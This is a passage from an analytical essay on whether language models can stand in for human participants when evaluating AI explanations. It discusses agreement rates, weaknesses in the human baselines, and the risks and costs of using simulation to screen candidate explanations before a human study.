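The overall average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the first three tasks had only three conditions each. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and half of those rankings give an agreement of 0.5 or 1. Matching the human ranking exactly is a better test, and the 14 models did so in 18 of 42 attempts, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This is real evidence of agreement, but language models learn from much of the same text, so their results are not independent.

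The human results are uncertain too. In the rule-learning task, the human averages were only 2 or 3 points apart, so the "correct" order may be partly due to chance. For the loan task, Kenny and colleagues checked only whether the models, like people, were less willing to make bigger changes. They did not compare the models' ratings with people's.

In the income task, the condition without explanations also had no AI advice, which is a familiar flaw. Kenny and colleagues admit that comparisons with this condition "do not isolate explanation utility from advice alone". Only the comparison between the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem.

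They also tried a version in which the models worked out people's professions from short biographies, but moved it to an appendix because the models were already very accurate without help. More capable models may therefore be worse stand-ins for ordinary people, at least on tasks that people find hard.

More models reproduced the human order when the difference between the human averages was larger (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). Simulated participants are therefore likely to be least reliable for small differences, which also take the most human participants to detect. The effects of explanations are typically small, adding only about one percentage point to the accuracy of people who already have AI advice. Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would do.

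### Screening explanations or skipping the user study?

The best argument for simulation is that it could reduce the number of people a user study needs. Suppose a team has ten candidate explanations and wants 64 people per group, enough to detect a moderate effect. Comparing all ten with advice alone would take 704 people. If a simulation first narrowed the ten to two, the study would need only 192. Chen, Rawshan, Kenny and their colleagues all recommend simulation as a preliminary step, and none presents it as a replacement for human participants.

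Researchers risk stopping after the preliminary step. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) calls testing with end users "not feasible" for a system meant to serve many kinds of people. It proposes having language models play the users and judge the explanations, but acknowledges doubts about whether such results can replace human ones. If researchers relied on these results alone, they would still be assuming that an explanation is clear, now because it seems clear to a language model rather than to themselves.

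The call by Pičulin and colleagues to rely less on functional evaluation also applies to simulated users. Researchers can confirm that a simulation works only by comparing it with results from human participants, which are scarcest for new kinds of explanation. If developers adjust explanations to score well with simulated users, a high score may no longer show that real users would benefit.

Screening is easiest to defend when it removes explanations that lack the necessary information. If a model trained to stand in for users can't answer a question with the help of an explanation, most people probably can't either, unless they have knowledge the model lacks. The model's success is weaker evidence that people will succeed. With LIME, the model scored 100% and people scored 69%.

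A simulation may also reject an explanation that people would have found useful, and researchers would not notice if they tested only the explanations it selected. They could check for this by adding one randomly chosen rejected explanation to the human study. In the example above, that would require another 64 people.
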